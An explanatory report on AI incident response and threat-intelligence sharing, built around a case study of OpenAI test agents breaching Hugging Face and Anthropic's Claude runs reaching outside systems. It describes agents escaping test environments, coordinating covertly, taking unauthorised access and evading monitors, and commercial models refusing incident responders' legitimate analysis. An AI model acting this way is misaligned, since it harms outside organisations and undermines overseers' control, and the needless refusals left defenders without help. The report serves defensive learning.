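# How organisations respond together to AI incidents: technical bodies, regulators, police and threat-intelligence sharing

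## What an AI incident response network is and who takes part

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or to unauthorised access to someone's computers or data. It often involves the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it, and the people and organisations whose systems, data or safety it affects (the affected parties). A response network is the group of organisations that share information and divide the work when an incident happens. Apart from the affected parties, most members, such as computer emergency teams, regulators and the police, already exist for other purposes.

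In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human direction, to reorder surgical supplies. The agent runs on a model hosted by its developer. The agent attaches a file of patient records to an order and e-mails it to a supplier. The hospital can switch the agent off, but it cannot see why the model picked that file. The developer could investigate, but nobody has told it which of its customers' sessions to examine. The supplier does not know whether other firms have received similar records.

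If the hospital's mail filter had stopped the message, the event would have been a near miss, something that could have become an incident but caused no harm. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm of one of four kinds: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that most policy-oriented ones follow the OECD in requiring actual harm, while public collections such as the AI Incident Database also include events that nearly caused harm. Laws set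 their own thresholds. Whether near misses count matters because a blocked message and a delivered one can have the same cause, and organisations that share only reports of actual harm won't learn of that cause until it has hurt someone.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are three different activities within a network, but people often use the terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them on four points. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

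| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After a defined event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
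| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the hospital's case, warning other hospitals is information sharing, notifying the data protection authority is incident reporting, and disabling the agent and getting the supplier to delete the file are incident response.

The Forum wants to keep the three apart because a badly drawn rule for one can damage another. If telling its peers about a problem obliges a company to report it to a regulator, the company will tell them less. A deadline set on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause will produce unreliable early reports. Receiving reports also does not give an authority the staff to act on them. The Forum draws these points from other industries and offers no measurements for them, though the first is plausible. Its own members share information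 under a voluntary agreement of March 2025.

The Forum's view that near misses should be left mostly to voluntary channels is more open to dispute. It argues that broad mandatory triggers bury the serious signals. Sidhu and colleagues review the opposing case for mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, which rests partly on the point that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate. The Forum's members would bear the burden of such a rule, so their preference is unsurprising, but Sidhu and colleagues also accept that a wider duty may strain the authorities that have to read the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses a role for both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

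### Who takes part

The United States already has a scheme for dividing the work in ordinary cyber incidents. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a public draft from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), assumes that no single stakeholder or federal agency can meet every need. It splits the response into protecting the victim's assets, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence, and the victim's recovery. In an AI incident the model's developer also plays a large part, so there are five main kinds of participant.

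Developers hold the model and the logs of its inputs and outputs. They can also take most of the technical measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these, such as retraining the model, rolling it back to a version known to be safe, cutting off a customer's access, and restricting what agents may do. But developers can see only what happens on their own servers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company hosting a model can tie each call to an account but cannot see the agent's tools, the software around it, or what the agent does to other people's systems.

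The affected organisations have the e-mail, the altered file and the odd traffic, which make up the other half of the evidence. They include the hospital, which deployed the agent, and the supplier, which had no involvement with it. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. The hospital can disconnect the agent and change its passwords, but it cannot repair the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response as mainly the work of the developer's own teams. That fits a fault the developer notices first, but here the hospital handles the first hours of the response. Under CISA's draft, a private victim also runs its own recovery, typically without federal involvement.

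The two sides may lack the skill to interpret the evidence, and they may not trust each other. Technical analysis bodies can supply both the skill and the trust. One kind is the computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which handles security incidents for a company or a whole country and works with other such teams. A newer kind is the government institute that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the US standards agency, NIST, and leads a taskforce on the national-security risks of AI models, which by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These bodies usually lack the authority to order a developer to hand over logs, so they depend on an invitation or on another organisation's powers.

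Sector regulators have powers over only one industry. A health regulator can demand answers from a hospital, but the developer of the AI model the hospital uses may be outside the regulator's remit or country. Putting more pressure on the party the regulator can reach does not solve this, because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues, it makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Regulators' powers can also make companies guarded about what they share. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty.

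Police can search, seize and arrest. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes the American scheme, in which the Department of Justice and the FBI are among the leading agencies. Under this scheme, investigators collect evidence at the victim's site, look for further victims and seek chances to disrupt the attacker. The search for further victims helps everyone else in the network. But police need a suspected crime, and they may have no suspect if an AI agent simply attached the wrong file.

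Much of the communication between these participants goes through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies through which companies in one sector exchange threat information. The health sector has Health-ISAC. Its chief security officer complains that legal exposure still keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents, in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The White House ordered an equivalent for AI in 2025, but in February 2026 a CISA official could give no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Senders mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that rely on convention and trust to limit how far a document may travel. RED limits it to the named recipients, AMBER to the recipient's organisation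 and its clients, and GREEN to the wider community, while CLEAR lets anyone see it.

### What AI adds to an ordinary cyber incident

Much of the hospital's trouble would be the same if a clerk had sent the file. One difference is that the same model serves many other customers, whose agents may be making the same mistake. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people use through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, in several versions and modes. To fix a fault, the developer needs to know which of these was in use. Yet most of the 12 reporting systems surveyed in the paper collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Some flaws affect several developers' models, and recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each developer separately. Eight of the 12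 systems do some coordinating with other organisations, but a finder cannot count on it.

A second difference is that the developer may hold the only record of how the model behaved, while the victim may not know which developer to ask. Chocron and colleagues illustrate this with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in the test that had produced it, but the source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authority work with the model's host to trace such agents. The authority would plant a distinctive phrase in material that the agent will read, and the host would search a narrow window of its logs for that phrase to find the account. This requires a host that keeps logs and cooperates,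 and it cannot trace agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. Chocron and colleagues also acknowledge that human attackers pose the same problem and that ordinary detective work can solve single cases, but they worry about the number of future cases.

AI incidents can also differ from conventional security incidents in their cause. Conventional security reporting assumes an attacker, a weakness and a victim, and fixing the weakness usually makes the system safer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts, notes that recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic do not follow that pattern, because agents exceeded their intended limits and got into outside systems without authorisation. There may be no intruder to identify and no single flaw to patch. Investigators have to reconstruct a sequence of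 reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, and the conditions that produced it may never have existed during testing.

This makes it unclear whose job the incident is. Security staff protect a system from malicious outsiders, while safety staff protect people from harm the system might cause. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an essay on the OECD's website, explains why the two groups handle information differently. Security staff want to know how an attacker could exploit a weakness and how many people know about it. If few do, they prefer to keep it quiet until a fix is ready. Much of that is irrelevant to an accident with no adversary. On the first day, nobody can say whether the hospital's leak happened because the model made a mistake or because someone hid an instruction in a document that the agent read. The essay therefore calls for a clear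 path for a "safety" incident to become a "security" one. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often run two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, so people reporting an incident face this division before anyone inside the company does.

### Gaps in the present arrangements

Sidhu and colleagues looked for weaknesses at each stage from defining an incident to learning from it. Some weaknesses concern how incidents are counted. If one model's fault leaks records at ten hospitals, there is no agreement on whether that is one incident or ten. Some incident collections also sort cases by cause and others by harm. Sidhu and colleagues see little wrong with that, because the two schemes are useful for different questions. They are more concerned about conflicting definitions, because a definition determines the obligations that parties have to each other.

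Sidhu and colleagues find that the larger gaps are in monitoring and reporting. Signs of an incident are spread across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on a model, so no single actor sees them all. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents within a single company. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how harm is detected elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues also read the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. About half indicated a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, and only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to trace a model's outputs or behaviour downstream. The companies may do more than they publish. No AI scheme yet collects near misses as routinely as mature high-risk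 industries do.

Report forms differ because their designers have not agreed what a report is for. The European Commission's form focuses on identifying the product, while the OECD's covers more about how and where people were using it. A report might need to explain the cause, or only show that someone should investigate. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that allows for both purposes, with initial, follow-up and final reports under one reference number and a place to mark dates and damage as known, estimated or unknown. The hospital could use such a form to report on the first day what left its mail server and what it suspected was the cause, then add the full explanation once the developer had searched its logs.

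## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Their test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it puts on its products to see the models' full ability. The agents left their isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

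The table below is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, before anyone knew who the attacker was. The last column gives the number of days to 20 July, when the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened inside OpenAI, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, separately examined the models' behaviour.

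| Date (2026) | Event | Days before the link |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected server offline | 15 |
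| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used | 14 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | 13 |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | 4 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | 3 |
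| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, and responders begin stopping the tests | 1 |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and recognise that the two incidents are one | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions | |

OpenAI made the link with Hugging Face 23 days after the first security alert. Hugging Face had not yet been breached during the first 14 days, and stopping the tests then would probably have prevented the breach. After the first compromise on 11 July, OpenAI took another nine days to make the link. For the first five of those days, Hugging Face had not gone public, so OpenAI could have learned of the breach only from its own records or a private warning. For the last four, anyone at OpenAI could have read that autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face.

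### The warnings inside OpenAI

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team first noticed in late May, before any alert, that models under test were reaching the open internet. The team also saw agents using a server meant for distributing software packages as a message board. OpenAI's chronology records no escalation at that point.

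On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run's agents were using the package server to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so staff could easily mistake traffic that looks like hacking for normal test activity.

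A week later the agents' heavy use knocked out the package server. The responders came back, and this time they found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They opened a security incident on 5 July, took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running within about five and a half hours of their opening the incident. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet shortly after midnight on 8 July.

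The responders found the weakness, closed it, told the vendor and restored the service, which would have been a respectable response to an ordinary intrusion. But they did not change the agents' behaviour. The agents went back to the same kind of task, with the same reasons to look for a way out, and found another one. The events of 5 to 8 July support Pustozerova and colleagues' point that such incidents may have no single flaw to patch.

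The people in charge also lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet the on-call staff had described it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, drawing on METR's findings, reports a total of about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 notes and messages.

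OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and other coverage of the August report led with this admission. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. According to the summary, two employees told executives months before the incident that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the employees' e-mails, but the claim that no further protections followed comes from unnamed workers. If the account is right, better escalation from the on-call staff would have helped only if executives were ready to delay a test.

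### Hugging Face's response and the AI tools that refused to help

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through its own monitoring, in which a language model sorts security signals from routine noise. It closed the two routes the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The intrusion had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had delayed its response.

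*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) confirms that Hugging Face reported the case to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The police therefore began with an apparent crime by an unknown attacker.

The investigators wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, but their requests had to include the attacker's commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, identified one of the models as Anthropic's Fable 5, according to a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*.

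Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without going through a provider. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, including live credentials, within the company.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, through which vetted security teams use its models for defensive work. The access came too late for this attack, since Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and finished much of the analysis by 16 July, but it may help with the next one. To help in the first hours of an incident, a provider would have to vet defenders beforehand. Hugging Face similarly recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves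 before they need it. It adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

Most other victims would find this advice harder to follow. Hugging Face hosts AI models and had the staff and machines to switch to another model during an incident. The hospital in the earlier example would have neither, and would probably depend on a security contractor, a national CSIRT or the model's provider.

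### How the two investigations met

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. It said the model might be a commercial one whose user had got round its safeguards, or an open-weight one with no restrictions. The attack in fact came from a developer's own test, a possibility Hugging Face had not mentioned.

OpenAI did not consider it either. After reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, four days after the intrusion ended, but only to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same date and reason. Although OpenAI's agents had carried out the intrusion, both companies treated the conversation as one between a supplier and a worried customer.

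The second alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests connected with the package server. Nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them, according to the account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

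Three pieces of evidence then fitted together:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found.
- The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared in both investigations.

The credentials alone would have been weak proof that both companies were dealing with the same intruder, because some of those the agents used were exposed on the internet, where two unrelated intruders could have found them. The server name was stronger evidence because it pointed to OpenAI's own network, and the shared account showed that both companies were following the same attacker's storage.

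All three are indicators, meaning evidence that another organisation can search for in its own records. Hugging Face had extracted indicators from its logs by 16 July but put none in its public disclosure. Publishing indicators can warn an attacker who may still be active, and a working credential cannot safely be published. But Hugging Face could have sent the account name and the server name privately to the large AI developers, under one of the restricted Traffic Light labels. OpenAI could then have searched for them on the day they arrived. Even without such a message, if Hugging Face had already noticed the server name by the time of the contact on 17 July, either side might have saved three days by asking whose server it was.

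OpenAI might also have made the connection on its own. Hugging Face's disclosure described a swarm of agents in short-lived test environments, apparently built on tools for security research. OpenAI had been running similar cyber tests on the same days, and eleven days earlier it had opened an incident over agents that took control of a server. Searching its outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's addresses would have been a natural check. But someone would have had to read the disclosure with the 5 July incident in mind, and the leaders handling that incident did not know how far the agents had been working together.

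The delay did not cause Hugging Face to lose more data, because the company had already shut the agents out. But it let the agents go on compromising OpenAI's own network until 19 July. It also left Hugging Face's staff and the police looking for an attacker whom OpenAI could have identified, and left the owners of other accounts unaware that the agents had used them.

### Publication and shutdown

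OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, one day after the link. It called the event an unprecedented cyber incident and described its work with Hugging Face as a partnership. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the word "partnership". In her view, Hugging Face had caught someone exploiting security holes and then learned it was OpenAI, according to The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). The National could not establish whether OpenAI had told the US government. The FBI declined to comment, and the White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not replied by publication.

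Gebru has a point about the July post. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the alert on 19 July, but it did not mention the sighting in May, the alert on 27 June or the incident on 5 July. Those became public at Black Hat in early August and in the report of 26 August. But waiting for a complete account would have left other developers and possible victims uninformed for another five weeks, and OpenAI labelled its findings as preliminary.

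OpenAI took longer to contain the incident than to disclose it. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after it knew which models were responsible, it found and shut down one more saved version that had seen little use. Axios reported that in late August the company was still pausing some model work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra.

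On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. Of the four, they used one as a relay and staging point and one for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. Some of these may be among the public tools, such as text-sharing and screenshot sites, that OpenAI had mentioned without naming and that the agents used without breaking into anything.

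### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same problem in its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On the first day it found runs that worried it and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

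These models could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything.

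The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and for about three months neither the developer, the test company nor the victim noticed it. In the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face's own monitoring raised the alarm, and its findings gave OpenAI something to match against. In Anthropic's cases, no victim raised an alarm. The only usable record was in Anthropic's own files, which it searched because a competitor had published an account of an embarrassing incident. This is good evidence for the value of public disclosure, stronger than the usual general appeals to shared learning, because the sequence is so short and Anthropic itself names the cause.

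In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest case known until then. Its first review, in July, had relied on AI agents to choose which transcripts to examine, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, which had not yet properly begun. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four it knew of.

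Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had also acted recklessly. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's statements alone, and blames its wish to disclose quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about early reports applies here. Anthropic could establish within days whom the incidents had affected, and later only had to make an addition to that finding, but it revised its account of the cause within two months.

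The Next Web also argues that few developers could afford to examine hundreds of millions of transcripts to find out about an incident. Any duty to report begins when a company knows about an incident, so a developer that does not look has nothing to report.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's changes. Anthropic now blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to checking that the environment is sealed before each test, stating in the prompt which systems are off limits, confirming that the task has a solution, and stopping any run that goes outside its scope. The post mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after one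 of its own tests of Claude. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a sealed environment would not have been the remedy.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI's August report sets out a plan for handling the next warning differently. The plan relies on automated monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When a monitor detects something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves.

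OpenAI also expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

Under the second limit, a run stops if staff are unsure about a severe alert. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule would have required someone to show that the alert was mistaken before the run could continue, and the responders could hardly have done so, since they had confirmed that the agents were misusing the server. However, the alert might not have counted as severe. It came from a conventional security tool and concerned scanning inside the network, and OpenAI is still working out which signals belong at which level.

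Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. A pause after half an hour would have come before the agents read those secrets. But the time limit alone would have made little difference, because responders did not know at the start which test the activity came from. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent.

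OpenAI says that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a catch in live use, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on its own incidents, they missed the worst one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions in real time did catch these behaviours reliably. OpenAI found that its own agents were very open in their reasoning when they tried to hide their cheating, so this kind of monitoring is more promising for them, at least while that remains true.

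OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing AI safety incident plan. Attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing another company's security will all be grounds for escalation. The procedure will specify which teams must take part and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The power to approve a restart matters because on 7 July testing resumed before the leaders in charge knew what the agents had been doing. In August, OpenAI was still aiming to monitor all internal uses of its models that involve tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company said it was doing so.

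The plan does less for organisations outside OpenAI. It gives staff half an hour to pause a test, but sets no time limit for warning a company that the agents may have reached. Someone will have authority to coordinate these warnings "where appropriate". The plan also does not require staff to compare an outside disclosure like Hugging Face's with OpenAI's open or recent incidents, a check that could have connected the two on 16 or 17 July.

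## How companies share threat intelligence with one another and with government

On 16 July 2026, a private message naming the agents' storage account could have connected the investigations at Hugging Face and OpenAI. That message would have been threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how they work and what traces they leave. Companies have shared threat intelligence about ordinary cyber attacks for years, and the basic steps are the same when the attacker is an AI agent.

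### One indicator, from sender to recipient

If Hugging Face had decided on 16 July to warn other companies, its investigators would first have had to choose what to send, because few of the events in their log would have meant anything to an outsider. The name of the storage account would have been a good choice because it was specific, the agents kept files there, and another company could search for it in minutes. The network addresses of the attacking machines would have been less useful, since the agents worked from short-lived environments and cloud providers soon reassign old addresses to other customers.

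The sender then removes customer data. A log entry that shows a machine contacting the account may also contain a user's access token or the name of a private dataset. The investigators would cut it down to the account name, the time, and a sentence on what the attacker did there. Stolen credentials need more care, so the sender can replace each one with a hash, a value that anyone can compute from the original but nobody can practically reverse. The recipient hashes the credentials in its own files and looks for a match. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files, so this would have worked too, but only after someone had opened those files.

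A sender can also remove too much information. Without a time, the recipient has to search months of logs, and without a note on confidence, it cannot tell whether an account belonged to a confirmed attacker or only looked odd. The checklist in CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to sharing information about attacks that involve AI, includes entries for the time, the level of confidence, and whether the sender saw the evidence directly or got it from another organisation.

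Next the sender chooses a Traffic Light label. RED would have been a poor choice here because, unlike AMBER, it would have stopped an analyst in OpenAI's security team from asking the researchers running the cyber tests whether the account was theirs. The sender must also decide how many companies to write to. Writing to more companies makes it more likely that one of them recognises the account, but also more likely that the attacker hears about it.

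The recipient searches its own records, which at OpenAI would have been outgoing traffic and test-run files from the second week of July. If it finds the account, it can send back anything else it found with it, as the two companies did on 20 July. If it finds nothing, it should say which systems it searched and how far back its logs go. Anthropic's first search of its own test runs missed an incident because it skipped a set of transcripts, and a reply of only "no match" would have hidden that gap. If the recipient does not reply, the sender cannot tell whether it searched and found nothing or did not search.

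### What a report about an AI system has to contain

An account name is enough to connect two investigations. Developers need more detail than ordinary cyber reports include to fix a model, as do other companies checking whether their own agents do the same thing. CISA's checklist covers some of the missing details.

| Detail | Why the recipient needs it | On CISA's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The developer has to search the right logs and repair the right model | Name, version, task, architecture, source and stage of the model's life |
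| Safeguards active at the time | Shows whether someone got round the safeguards or the operator had turned them off | Only defences that an attacker targeted, subverted or evaded |
| Prompts or pattern of behaviour | Other developers can look for the same requests or conduct | The adversarial prompt, with the response that shows it worked |
| Tools the agent could use | Shows which other organisations the agent may have reached | Agent platforms in use, and outside systems the model could access directly |

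CISA's checklist covers more than most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed. Its entries on safeguards and prompts are weak because CISA wrote the checklist with an attacker in mind. In the July incident, OpenAI itself had switched the safeguards off, and the prompts were ordinary test instructions. A report that followed the checklist could have left out both facts, which another developer would have needed to judge whether its own tests were at risk. It would help to add entries for the task the agent was working on and any safeguards the operator had disabled.

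Hugging Face could have described the agents' behaviour and the tools they used, but it did not know which model was involved. CISA accepts incomplete checklists, which matters for AI incidents because the victim and the developer can usually each fill in only part of one.

Companies that exchange many indicators use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), an open standard that security software can read, to avoid retyping them. A STIX file is made of typed objects. An "indicator" contains a pattern to search for, such as a web address, and a recipient uses a "sighting" to report that it has seen the indicator. The file can also carry a Traffic Light label. A STIX file could include the storage account, the package server's name and the times of the July attack.

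The AI details fit the STIX standard less well, and version 2.1 has no object for an AI model. A sender can enter the model's name and version as for any other software and put the rest in an extension, but the extension helps only if the recipient's tools recognise it. Behaviour is even harder to encode, because STIX patterns work best on exact values and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, can be reworded endlessly. To recognise a reworded jailbreak, the recipient needs examples to test against or a description that a person or another model can apply.

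MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, has dealt with part of this by giving attacks common names. Its ATLAS catalogue lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems, as its older ATT&CK catalogue does for ordinary intrusions, and CISA asks senders to cite both where they can. Since late 2024 MITRE has also run a scheme for companies to submit anonymised accounts of AI incidents. The shared names save time when two firms have met the same kind of attack. They fit the July incident badly, because ATLAS describes what an adversary does to an AI system, and in that incident the AI system itself attacked, with no adversary directing it. The important part of a report on such a case therefore still has to be written in plain prose.

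### Three American channels

The United States has two channels for getting AI threat intelligence to people who can use it, and plans for a third.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | CISA's playbook | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | January 2025 | Ordered in July 2025, apparently not open |
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Partners in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative; others may e-mail | Undecided; meant to link AI companies, government and critical infrastructure |
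| Scope | Flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and their dangerous capabilities | Cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI; AI safety excluded | AI security threats across infrastructure sectors |
| Permitted use | Nine listed safety and security purposes | Cyber defence, within the Traffic Light label | Undecided |
| Results | Improvements at member companies, without figures | None given in the playbook, which dates from the launch | None |

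### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what the companies could exchange. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had already tried sharing information less formally by briefing researchers at other companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports.

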